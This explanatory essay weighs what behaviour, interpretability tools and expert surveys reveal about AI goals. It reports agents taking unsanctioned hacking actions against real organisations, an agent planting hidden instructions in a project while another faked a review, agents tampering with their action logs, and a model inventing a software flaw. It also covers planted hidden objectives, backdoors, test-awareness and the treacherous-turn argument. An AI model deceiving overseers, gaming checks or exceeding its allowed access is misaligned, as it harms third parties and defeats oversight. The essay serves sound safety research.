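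Poor instructions played a larger part in another incident in 2026. AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, but OpenAI notes that nobody had told them explicitly what they could and couldn't do with it.

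The programmer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising", since AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. This is a fair criticism of the setup, but it doesn't fully excuse the agents. In one run, an agent tried to slip hidden instructions into someone else's software project while a second agent pretended to have reviewed the code, which a person would know was wrong without a written rule. According to IT Brief UK, AISI's explanation is that the agent persistently pursued the objective it had been given. On 1 October the institute described security changes it had since made to its evaluations.

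### Missing numbers and missed warnings

Neither incident shows how often models misbehave in ordinary use. AISI's 10 out of 122 runs amount to about 8 percent, but all the runs were of a hacking challenge with the filters off. The attacking agents at OpenAI came from a test with tens of thousands of agents, some of which could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow. Nobody publishes how much work models do without incident, so we can't calculate a rate. If reported incidents rose from 10 one year to 30 the next while use grew tenfold, the rate of reported incidents would have fallen by 70 percent, although the news would make models seem to be getting worse.

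Incidents can still be evidence of whether people would notice a problem in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. In late May, a team at the company saw an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to another such board, and they decided the test didn't need to stop. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut out the agents, OpenAI linked them to the attack. It says its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which wasn't running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

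That estimate depends on the agents having written down what they were doing. At least a fifth of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied wanted to tamper with the records of their actions, and about 7 percent managed to fake small parts of them. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about tampering focused on the automated scorer. They showed very little interest in deceiving people, and as far as the investigators could tell, they did not try to disguise their reasoning. An agent with a reason to hide its plans from people would have been much harder to catch.

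## What behaviour and inspection can reveal about a system's goals

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down what they were after, so investigators could learn most of their motives by reading. If a system doesn't explain itself, or people can't trust its explanations, they have to infer its goals from its behaviour or its internal workings. Good behaviour is weak evidence of good goals, because a system with bad goals may have reason to behave the same way while people can still correct it.

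### Many goals fit the same behavior

Suppose a shop owner employs two cashiers. One is honest, and the other is honest only while the owner checks the till. She checks it every evening for a thousand evenings, and the money is always right. She now knows that neither cashier steals when she checks, but not which one she could safely leave in charge. Another thousand checks wouldn't help, because both cashiers would pass them, so she would need a check that the second cashier didn't expect.

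Statisticians call something identifiable if enough data of the available kind would reveal it. A cashier's honesty is not identifiable from checks the cashier sees coming, because a dishonest cashier can act like an honest one during them. The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what an agent wants from how it acts. Ng and Russell found in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that a large set of reward functions fits an agent's behavior even if the agent always acts in the best possible way for its goal. For example, if every outcome is worth zero to the agent, anything it does is optimal. They suggested choosing a reward function that most clearly favors the observed behavior over the alternatives, but this is a rule of thumb, and the true reward function may be different.

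Real agents make mistakes, which adds a second unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function R, which is what it wants, and a planner p, which is how it turns wants into actions. Together they produce the agent's policy π, meaning what it does in each situation:

p(R) = π.

An observer who knows a system's policy π perfectly still can't work out its reward function R, because for any reward function there is some planner that would produce the same behavior. Someone who carries an umbrella when it rains may want to stay dry and plan sensibly. They may also want to get wet but consistently choose the worst way to do it, or carry the umbrella out of habit without wanting anything. The second kind of explanation works for any agent, since reversing both the goal and the way the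 planner chooses actions leaves the behavior unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that our usual preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the stranger ones. In their account, the backwards explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only reverses the planner and the goal, and the habit explanation is simpler than either. To choose the sensible explanation, an observer has to assume something about how the agent plans or what it wants, and no amount of observation can supply that assumption.

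Their paper is about learning what people want, and the goals of AI systems are easier to infer in one respect. Developers train a model to succeed at tasks, so we can dismiss the idea that it always does the opposite of what it wants. But the model could still be like the cashier, who plans well and has a reason to behave.

More varied observations can also help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that, under certain assumptions about how an agent chooses, an observer can recover its reward function by seeing it pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments. A similar approach works in practice. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, describes asking Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not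 Google or OpenAI. The comparison revealed a bias toward Claude's maker that no single answer would have shown, because changing the company would affect a biased model's answers differently from an impartial model's, and the researchers could easily create both situations.

An indifferent superintelligence might behave like a benevolent one until it had a good chance of getting what it wants at humans' expense. Nobody can safely give it that chance to see what it does. A simulated chance might not be enough, because models can sometimes recognize tests and act differently in them.

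*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this limit formally. If a model's behavior can depend on signs that it is in a test, then passing any finite set of tests shows only that it is one of the systems that would pass them, some of which may behave very differently elsewhere. The result holds whether the model is behaving strategically or has merely learned habits that happen to fit the tests. It does not establish how common such systems are, so a developer with good reason to think that training rarely produces them could still be somewhat reassured when a model passes.

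### The treacherous turn

Bostrom gave a reason to expect capable systems with bad goals to behave well at first. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, imagines a period in which self-driving vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they become smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research team then tests a much more general system in a closed environment, finds it more cooperative as its intelligence grows, and lets it out, with disastrous results. He calls the change in its behavior the treacherous turn. The version of his argument that involves deliberate deception has four premises:

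1. The system has a final goal that people would not want it to pursue without limit.
2. While the system is weak, people can shut it down or change its goal, and would do so if they knew what the goal was.
3. The system understands this and is able to behave well for as long as it needs to.
4. It eventually becomes too strong for people to stop, and it can tell when this has happened.

If all four are true, the system will behave well while it is weak and stop once it is strong. Until then, its behavior should even improve as it gets smarter, because it will be better at working out what people want to see. Both a good system and a treacherous one would therefore produce the trend that reassures the researchers in Bostrom's story.

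Bostrom warns against reading the argument too narrowly. The system may not care about its own survival, for instance, if it expects its developers to give their next system a similar goal. It might then break down in a way that seems to teach the developers something reassuring, so that they trust the next system more.

In another of his examples, the system is not hiding anything at first. Its final goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and while its abilities are limited, the best way to do this is to give useful answers, be pleasant and make money. Later it becomes intelligent enough to realize that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would work better. Early tests, even with a perfect lie detector, could not have revealed a plan to use electrodes, because the system did not yet have one.

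The argument doesn't support its first premise. Someone who thinks that training gives models good goals can accept the other three premises and still expect no treacherous turn. So good behavior leaves open whether a system is treacherous, but we shouldn't conclude that it probably is.

The third premise is also quite demanding. A system with a bad goal has to conceal it from the moment it has that goal, and a less capable system may try and fail. Evans says that present models are "not super strategic". In one Anthropic experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible. It added that people wouldn't like this, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful and harmless, a clumsy deception that people caught.

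If AI systems generally go through a stage of deceiving people clumsily, people may get a warning before any system can do it reliably. To make use of the warning, they would have to find out where the goal came from, since training the model not to write about the goal could leave it in place. Capabilities would also have to grow slowly enough for some system to spend time at this stage. The sponsor's case would have no such stage, because the danger there comes from a new idea rather than from something hidden all along.

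### What clean tests can show

If a system with bad goals hides them imperfectly, it should slip occasionally, and a large number of clean tests should count in a system's favor. How much they count depends on how often a bad system would slip. Call this rate s, and let b be the chance we gave to bad goals before testing. If a good system never fails, then after n clean tests the chance of bad goals is

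b(1 − s)ⁿ / [b(1 − s)ⁿ + (1 − b)].

The table starts from even odds, so b is 0.5.

| How often a bad system slips | Chance of bad goals after 3,000 clean tests | Clean tests needed to reach 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 tests | Almost 0% | About 290 |
| Once in 1,000 tests | 5% | About 2,900 |
| Once in 10,000 tests | 43% | About 29,000 |
| Once in 100,000 tests | 49% | About 290,000 |
| Never | 50% | No number is enough |

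If a system shows no sign of bad goals in three thousand tests, the strength of that evidence depends on the slip rate, which is how often a system with bad goals would reveal them in a test. The results are strong evidence against bad goals if such a system would be careless, but almost no evidence if it would be careful. Nobody knows the slip rate, and it probably falls as systems become more capable. If it fell by more than a factor of ten with each new model, a developer who ran ten times as many tests on each model as on the last would still learn less each time.

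The conclusion also depends on how likely bad goals seemed before testing. Suppose an optimist puts the chance of bad goals at 10 percent, a pessimist puts it at 90 percent, and both agree that a bad system would slip once in 1,000 tests. After 3,000 tests without a slip, the optimist's estimate falls to about 0.5 percent and the pessimist's to 31 percent. If they instead agree that a bad system would slip once in 100,000 tests, both estimates change by less than half a percentage point. People like Garriga-Alonso and Yudkowsky could therefore reason correctly from the same test results and still disagree.

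Even without considering a system's goals, we can use test results to estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. If a system fails at rate p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. So if a system passes all n tests, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent, so 3,000 versions of the same question would count as far fewer than 3,000 tests.

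Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a typical test set has hundreds or thousands of queries, while released models process billions every day. Showing with 95% confidence that a model fails at most once in a billion queries would take about three billion tests without a failure.

Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast the risk of bad answers across a much larger set of queries. They estimate the probability that each query produces a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it does. One query might produce one once in a million attempts and another once in 50. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they include more queries, and extend the trend. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, their forecasts of misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent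 of the time.

This is an improvement for ordinary failures, such as a model occasionally explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. But it requires the test queries to be a fair sample of those the model will receive in use. A system that misbehaves only when it could win would break this requirement, because it would have no chance to win during the test. Its failure rate could stay at zero through any number of tests and then rise suddenly.

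### Looking inside the model

The shop owner could tell her cashiers apart if she could read their minds while they counted the money. Interpretability researchers try to do something similar with AI models by studying their internal computations. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations, which determine what the model writes. A hidden goal has to affect these numbers whenever it affects behavior, so researchers could in principle find it there, but they have to work out what the numbers mean.

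One way to test an inspection method is to plant a goal in a model and see whether people who don't know the goal can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025. They taught a model that the automatic graders in its training had certain biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to please those graders and hide this aim from users. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it was hiding, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

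That is a good result, because the model had learned to hide its objective and the teams hadn't been told what it was. But it covers only one objective in one model, and the same experts can't repeat the test.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested a more direct approach. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary English. In one test, the oracle had to name a secret word that another model hinted at but never said. It was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. On models that followed secret coded instructions, it scored 59 percent against 52. The researchers knew each secret, so they could check every answer.

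An accuracy of 21 percent is impressive for a word the model never says, but the oracle was still wrong about four times out of five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often guesses incorrectly and was not trained to express uncertainty. Its replies are fluent whether they are right or wrong, so someone without an answer key would struggle to tell which are which.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may answer correctly without reading the model's thoughts, by reconstructing the text the model was processing and answering from that, as any reader could. Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule this out with models that had learned facts about invented people. They gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name and asked for facts such as the person's favorite food. Oracles for three open models averaged about 14 percent,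 compared with 5 percent for the same models without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. The oracles were therefore picking up information that wasn't in the text, though not reliably.

Evans, who helped supervise this research, calls the results promising but mixed. He thinks oracles may be able to tell when a malicious backdoor, a hidden behavior that responds to a secret trigger, is active. He is less hopeful about finding an inactive backdoor or identifying its trigger. This seriously limits oracles' use against a treacherous turn, because a system that hasn't yet considered taking control may have no such thought to read. Oracles do have one advantage over behavioral tests, because models currently get no training feedback on how their thoughts look to an oracle, so training doesn't directly teach them to disguise those thoughts. That would change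 if developers began rewarding models for reassuring readings.

### Words a model doesn't say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens. It lists the words that a model is ready to use at a given moment, even if it never writes them. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ],

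where h_ℓ is the activation at that layer and h_final is the activation at the last layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first would alter the second. E is an average over many positions in a thousand texts, which picks out a general readiness to say something instead of an effect peculiar to one text. The researchers multiply an activation by J_ℓ and convert the result into words in the way the model itself does at its last layer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", though the model wrote neither.

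The researchers used the lens on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to please its graders. As the model began to answer questions like "What is 17 times 23?", "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's 25 highest-ranked words. They never appeared for a comparison model without the planted objective. An older tool, the logit lens, found neither word at either position where both tools were used.

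They also examined the model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and become broadly misaligned. On ordinary requests, such as writing a program to check credit card numbers, the lens showed words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" as the model began its reply. It showed almost none of these words for a comparison model. On requests that had nothing to do with programming, the lens showed no sign of the problem.

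The lens can also reveal something about models without a planted goal. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked it to find a flaw in a piece of software. The model found none and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared in the readings as it changed its plan, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word connected with deception. In this case, the model's behavior confirmed the reading.

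A stronger check is to change the activations and see whether behavior changes. When the researchers suppressed the patterns linked to words such as "fictional" and "simulation" in Sonnet 4.5, the model called the blackmail scenario a test in 3 percent of runs instead of 71 percent, and it became more likely to attempt blackmail. These patterns therefore contributed to its good behavior. Even so, the model usually declined, on the grounds that blackmail was wrong.

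However, the words the lens shows are not enough to identify a model's goals. Just before the model replied in this scenario, the lens showed "leverage", "assassination" and "murder". An inspector who saw only those words might have expected something terrible, but without the suppression the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. A model has to represent murder whether it is rejecting it or planning it, so it takes further work to learn which the model is inclined to do.

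The lens may also miss things. It covers only concepts that fit into a single unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one, and many important concepts don't. Anthropic reports that Claude could still converse normally when researchers blocked the part of its processing that the lens reads, although it lost its more complex reasoning. So a model does a great deal without the kind of thought the lens can detect. According to the paper, a sufficiently practiced form of misbehavior might work this way too, as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking.

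### From planted goals to unknown ones

Nearly all the firm evidence for these methods comes from goals that researchers planted. A goal that arose by accident might be harder to find. Researchers usually plant a behavior with a little extra training on one subject, and earlier work suggests that this changes a small part of the model that is fairly easy to interpret. A goal that developed over months of varied training could be spread much more widely through the model.

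*AuditBench* shows how much the method of planting a hidden behavior matters. Sheshadri and colleagues gave 56 models hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined each model repeatedly with various tools. The investigator made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if at least one was correct.

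The investigator's success rate averaged 51 percent on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing, and 22 percent on models that had learned from examples and received the stronger training. Tools for reading a model's internals helped with some of the easier models. The investigator found one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, and in 14 of 16 with one such tool, an activation oracle. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse on average with these tools than by conversation alone.

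The best tool overall used a second AI model to write many opening passages for the suspect model to continue, without looking inside the suspect model. It raised the success rate from 36 percent to 58 percent. Nobody knows which of the 56 models a dangerous future system would most resemble. If it resembled the ones that had learned best to keep their secret, the lower success rates on those models would be the relevant ones.

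A clean inspection is weaker evidence of good goals if inspectors overestimate how often they detect bad ones. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of having bad goals, and an inspection detects them 80 percent of the time with no false alarms. A clean inspection then lowers that chance to 17 percent. If the 80 percent was measured on planted goals and the true rate for accidental ones is 20 percent, the same result lowers it only to 44 percent, and inspectors could not tell from the result which rate applied.

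False alarms are another problem. In an experiment with a planted goal, there is always something to find, and the experimenters know what it is. Giving auditors ten guesses and requiring only one to be right is a reasonable way to compare tools, but an auditor of a real model would not know which guess was right, or whether any of them was. When Sheshadri and colleagues tested a tool that pushed a model's activations toward honesty, models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have. Suppose that 10 of 100 models have bad goals, and an inspection flags 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the others. It would flag 8 bad models and 18 good ones. A developer under pressure to release a flagged model could easily decide that the alarm was probably false.

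Auditors can reduce the problem by using a suspicious reading as a lead and then looking for behavior that confirms it, as the *AuditBench* investigator did when readings about regulation led it to question the model on AI policy. They could also better estimate how often they find things that aren't there by auditing models that have no planted goal, without knowing which those are. But nobody can calculate how many accidental goals an inspection misses without another way of finding them.

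### From today's model to its successor

Suppose researchers correctly determine that a model cares about people. Its developer will then train it further or build a successor, and the finding is evidence about the new system only if the goals persist.

Sometimes a tendency does survive later training. After its developers gave the cheating model safety training, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved on programming tasks, and the Jacobian lens still showed signs of deception, though weaker ones. Traits can even pass between models through data that seems unrelated to them. Evans and his colleagues taught a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they trained a second model on those numbers, it came to prefer owls too, especially if both models had started from the same base model.

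In other cases, a little training changes a model a great deal. Evans's team trained a model on 90 harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his taste in music. None of the facts named him, but together they fitted him. The model began to identify as Hitler and express his political views, which were nowhere in the data. A developer who checked each fact separately would have found nothing wrong. So developers can't assume that later training will leave good goals intact because it looks innocent, or that it will remove bad goals because it was meant to.

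Small doubts about whether a model's goals will persist through further training add up. If researchers are 95 percent sure that a model has good goals, and those goals have a 90 percent chance of surviving each of five rounds of training, the chance that the model starts with good goals and still has them at the end is about 56 percent (0.95 × 0.9⁵). Goals that change could still be good, but researchers could not tell this from their original assessment. The calculation also leaves out small errors that build up as the model is repeatedly modified.

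Inspecting every new model removes the need to assume that goals persist between generations, but the inspection method has to keep working. A method that correctly reads one generation may fail on the next if the new model reasons differently, and success on the old model wouldn't reveal the failure. The Jacobian lens, for example, depends on a model's thoughts corresponding to words people already have. A system that greatly exceeded the best human scientists would probably use some concepts that nobody has named. Researchers could plant new goals in each generation and check that they can still find them. This would catch some failures, but it would still be unclear whether planted goals resemble accidental ones.

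Correctly identifying a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do, even if the goal never changes. In Bostrom's example, a system that wants to make its sponsor happy eventually does so by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain. An earlier inspection report that the system really wanted to make him happy would have satisfied the sponsor. To predict the electrodes, the inspectors would have needed to know what the system would count as happiness once it could do things that neither they nor it had yet thought of.

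## What surveys and structured debates show about the disagreement

Neither behavior nor inspection can yet establish what a superintelligence would want, so people often ask experts how likely a bad outcome is. The answers measure expert opinion, not the goals of future systems. Because those opinions rest largely on the other kinds of evidence, counting a survey as additional evidence would count much of that evidence twice. Surveys are more useful for finding out where people disagree and what might change their minds.

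### Tools or agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind different views of the risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) replied. Of these, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, and 37 percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives.

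The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that we can always turn it off if it behaves badly, and that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to have drives for self-preservation and to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But the clusters overlapped. Overall, 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43 percent agreed that the risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent agreed with both.

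Field also compared professions, averaging their answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

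Safety researchers agreed only slightly more than the others that such drives will emerge, but they disagreed far more strongly with the claim that people can always turn a system off. Only about ten safety researchers took part, so their averages are rough. Still, these experts seem less divided over Omohundro's prediction than over whether people could stop a system with such drives.

Field writes in his abstract that only 21 percent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence. In his results, however, 21 percent is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16 percent who knew a little. So at least 37 percent had heard of it, and probably more, since the 63 percent may include some who had.

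Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to think we can always turn AI off, and Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. But the correlation was only −0.30, which accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the answers. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that supported Field's work, where they would have met these terms. Field also had respondents read a short passage about either the dangers of advanced technology or something less alarming, and found no clear difference in how their opinions changed.

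### Who answers, and what they are asked

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In September 2026 it published its latest results, from answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10 percent responded, and 1,580 people remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. Their median estimate of the chance that future AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10 percent. The mean was 18.3 percent, higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

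The median answer to this question was 5 percent in 2023, so it doubled in little more than a year, but the doubling probably overstates the change in opinion. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question in the newer survey, 51 percent of researchers gave a chance of at least 10 percent. If two in every hundred researchers had instead given an answer below 10 percent, the median would have fallen below 10 percent as well.

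Estimates vary much more with who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used a question adapted from the 2023 survey, and 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields answered a similar question in February 2026.

| Who answered | Median chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% |
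| AI safety leaders, February 2026 (by 2100) | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, before it began | Between 40% and 60% |

Most of these differences probably reflect who answered. As *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) acknowledges, the Harvard audience chose to come, and its survey also changed the wording and offered ranges instead of asking for a number. Most of the safety leaders had already concluded that the risk deserved their attention. AI Impacts, by contrast, probably reaches too few staff at the leading AI companies, because they publish less and less at the venues it draws respondents from.

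Palisade Research has published conversations with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and it says that those who agreed mostly had something to say. The interviews therefore show that some people close to the technology are very worried, but not how common that worry is.

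Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and the answer was 2042. When it asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify, and the researchers who ran the survey don't fully understand it. Questions about extinction are at least as unfamiliar, so there is little reason to think the answers to them are more stable.

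"Disempowerment" is a particularly ambiguous word. One of the 59 safety leaders put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another wouldn't call an outcome disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. We therefore can't infer from a median of 25 percent how many of them expect people to die.

Experts can seem more alarmed when a survey sets a lower threshold for catastrophic harm, even if their views are the same. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. But the definition of catastrophic harm included a loss of more than $100 billion, so an event could qualify without killing anyone.

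O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe because they think such questions treat researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future and hide how varied their concerns are. In mid-2024 they surveyed 4,260 AI researchers and asked what one thing worried them most about AI, without suggesting any answers. Only 3.4 percent of the answers named existential risk. Another 4.0 percent fell under alignment and control, compared with 10.6 percent for malicious use and 8.8 percent for misinformation.

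This can be reconciled with the AI Impacts survey, in which half of the researchers gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. A researcher could believe that and still name misinformation as their main worry because they are nearly certain it will do harm. The open question also recorded what researchers thought of first, whereas AI Impacts asked them to estimate the probability of an outcome it named. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. A question about one worry is not enough to support that conclusion, especially since 51 percent of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable.

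### Eight weeks of argument

Field suggests that some skeptics haven't heard the arguments. If that explains the disagreement, skeptics should change their minds after enough time discussing the arguments with good opponents. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al.) reports that 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants spent eight weeks on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

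Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were safety researchers and other people who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. On these calls, they had to summarize each other's views and look for questions that might change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

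At the start of the debate, the median skeptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.10 percent and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. At the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. Little of this small convergence came from the debate itself. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

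The two groups understood each other fairly well. In a final survey, each listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other side used. This is evidence against the idea that skeptics are merely uninformed, though 22 people chosen for their strong disagreement can't represent researchers in general.

The definition of catastrophe was also narrow. It covered extinction, or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that let billions of people live comfortably wouldn't count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate partly because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely than a catastrophe as FRI defined it.

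The groups were much closer on broader questions. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people in almost all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The median skeptic saw a 30 percent chance, and the median concerned participant a 40 percent chance, of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. They disagreed most about speed. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics by 2450.

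Some skeptics considered even their own estimates alarming, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Because even a small risk can seem alarming, many of them could hold this view while thinking that catastrophe is unlikely.

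### What a crux is worth

FRI asked participants for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. A good crux must be able to change someone's estimate by a lot and have a reasonable chance of doing so. A rogue AI completely destroying a city would change many minds, but someone who thinks that almost impossible expects to learn very little by waiting to see whether it happens.

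The calculation starts with how uncertain a person is. For an event with probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p).

This is zero when the person is sure either way and highest at 50 percent. Let U be the catastrophe and C the crux. The value of the crux is the amount by which the person expects their uncertainty about U to fall once they learn whether C has happened:

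value = H(P(U)) − [P(C) · H(P(U given C)) + P(not C) · H(P(U given not C))].

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sees a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35 percent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28 percent if it does and fall to 15.7 percent if it doesn't. She expects the answer to this crux to reduce her uncertainty from 0.2173 to 0.2128, a drop of 0.0045. That is about 2 percent of the reduction she would get from knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which made the crux comparable to the concerned group's best questions.

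Alice's two possible estimates must average to her present one (0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20). If she expected to end up higher on average, she should already have raised her estimate. By the same rule, someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that new evidence will raise it to 1 percent. A skeptic may therefore be open-minded and still expect to change very little.

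A different measure is whether resolving a crux would bring two people's estimates closer together. Suppose Alice's estimate is 1 percent and Bob's is 40 percent, but both would go to 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and below 1 percent if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, so nearly all of their disagreement will disappear once they learn whether it happened.

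FRI found nothing close to this. One of its best questions was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar evaluator would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair, with one person from each group, from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5 percent.

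### Why the two sides wanted different evidence

The table gives median forecasts for some of the most informative questions. Each number is a separate median, so a row may not match any one person's forecasts.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: chance of catastrophe if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: chance of catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
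| Evaluators conclude that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy their own expensive system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimates of catastrophe have halved | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI-caused extinction at least a 5% chance | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
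| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |

The two groups differed most clearly on how much a solution to alignment would matter. Both thought there was a 5 percent chance of one by 2030. It would reduce the concerned group's estimate of the risk from 25 percent to 2 percent, but it wouldn't change the skeptics' estimate. Theirs was already low without a theoretical solution because they thought that killing everyone is extremely hard, that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, and that society would respond to early signs of danger. They wanted to see whether anyone would develop technology capable of causing extinction, or whether an AI would actually seek power.

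The concerned group started instead from the precedent that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. They expected things to go badly if AI became far more capable than people before anyone had solved alignment. They could therefore learn more from progress on alignment, or from years in which dangerous abilities did not appear.

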